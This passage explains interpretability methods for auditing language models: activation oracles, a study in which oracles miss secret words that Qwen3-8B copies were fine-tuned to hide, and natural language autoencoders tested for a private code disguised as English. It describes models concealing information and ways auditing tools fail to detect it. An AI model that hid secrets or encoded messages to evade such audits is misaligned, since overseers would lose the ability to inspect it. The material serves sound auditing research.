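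PersonaQA comes from a 2025 paper by Millicent Li and colleagues, *Do natural language descriptions of model activations convey privileged information?* They use "privileged information" to mean information that the input text doesn't contain. They fine-tuned models on facts about fictional people, then gave the models prompts containing only a person's name. According to Karvonen and colleagues, earlier interpreters did slightly better than chance on this test, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

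Karvonen and colleagues rebuilt the dataset because the original isn't public. Their 14% result suggests that broader training helps an interpreter recover some privileged information, but not much. The fine-tuned models correctly answered more than 80% of open questions about these people. The activations may account for part of the gap, since linear probes reached only 25% on a related dataset. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 did better, at 35%, although its training differed in several ways.

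### Blind spots after fine-tuning

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* that training an oracle on the model under audit can make the oracle worse at reading what the analyst is looking for.

One experiment used copies of Qwen3-8B, each fine-tuned to give hints about one of five secret words, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. The model's chat template was used throughout, with thinking off. One oracle was trained on the original model and others on the fine-tuned copies, and each was asked to name the secret words. The results are for copies trained only on the hinting task.

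| Oracle's training activations | Named the exact word | Named it or something close in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94% | 99% |
| Copy with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| Copy with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

Each oracle failed on the secret word of the copy it was trained on. In copies with two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on a "leaf" copy gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, while an oracle trained on a "moon" copy did the reverse. The oracle probably learns to ignore the word because it is present in every training activation but is almost never part of the right answer.

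Linear probes inside the oracle could still tell the five words apart far better than chance. However, each word belonged to particular fine-tuned copies, so a probe might have recognised the copy instead of the word. Removing the oracle's fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23 restored some of the word's probability, which indicates that these layers help suppress it.

The effect was much smaller for copies trained to refuse questions about their secret, and the study covers one model and five words. The result is still a good reason to prefer an oracle trained on an earlier checkpoint, or to compare two oracles with different training. It also means that an oracle's failure to mention a property is weak evidence that the property is absent. A probe can check for a known property directly.

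### Can the activation be rebuilt from the description?

A natural language autoencoder offers another test, which needs no labelled examples. It consists of two language models. A verbalizer turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$, and a reconstructor receives only this text and tries to rebuild the activation as $\hat h$. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

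$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. The value is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average. If the reconstructor's mean squared error is 0.3 and the average's is 1.0, the FVE is 0.7.

Training starts with text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which serve as example descriptions for both models. This usually yields an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that allow a better reconstruction, while the reconstructor learns to use them. The finished autoencoders reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

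The two models could have developed a private code that only looks like English. To test this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) fell only slightly, so most of the information the reconstructor uses is in the ordinary meaning of the text.

They also used descriptions to change a model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 had to continue a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the line break mentioned "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit words in the description with mouse words, reconstructed an activation from each version and added the difference to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

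Adding a direction for "mouse" could simply make that word more likely. Another experiment is more informative because its edit to the description named no number that the model could repeat. The system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and the model usually gave an even one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and adding the resulting difference made odd numbers more common, and had a larger effect than a random vector. However, the original behaviour was fragile and didn't seem to occur in the public version of the model.

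A description can reconstruct an activation well and still contain false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions made many false claims about the source text, and the rate of false claims hardly changed during training. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names and quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more often true. On average, deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

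A robustness experiment on Qwen2.5-7B shows that descriptions can reconstruct activations well even when few of their claims are true. One autoencoder was trained from normal summaries and another from deliberately false ones. After reinforcement learning, their fractions of variance explained (FVEs) were almost the same, at 0.70 and 0.68. A judge model rated only 7.6% of the first autoencoder's claims as true, down from 21% before reinforcement learning, and 0.7% of the second's.

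One reason may be that even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder trained only on the paragraph about the final token reached an FVE of 0.67. A description can therefore score high because of a few correct details, even if the rest is wrong. The experiment used a small model and little training data, so larger autoencoders may produce more accurate descriptions. Still, the experiment shows that a high FVE doesn't mean each sentence in a description is true.

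For chat models, the autoencoder's training text also matters. About 95% of the training text for the Claude autoencoders resembled pretraining data, and the rest came from chat transcripts. The released autoencoders for open models used equal shares of chat and other text during reinforcement learning. An analyst should therefore measure the error at template tokens separately, as with the tuned lens.

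### What each test permits

The table gives the strongest claim that each kind of evidence supports. Each claim is about a specific detail, such as the child's fever, because one description can contain both well-supported and invented details.

| Evidence | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| One fluent description | A hypothesis about the activation |
| The content disappears without the insertion and with activations from unrelated chats | The inserted activation caused this content to appear |
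| The content changes with the context when the tokens stay the same | The activation carries information about the context, possibly just its wording |
| The content survives rewording, and a different kind of method also finds it | The activation contains the property in a form that doesn't depend on one target prompt |
| The content is correct, but a reader of the source text alone can't supply it | The activation contains information beyond the text |
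| Changing the content in the activation changes the reply as predicted | The model can use this information in its reply |

The rows don't strictly build on one another. An intervention can succeed without showing that the information goes beyond the text, and an interpreter can recover a secret word that has no effect on the reply being studied. If the content never appears, the analyst can report only that this interpreter, with these target prompts, didn't describe it.
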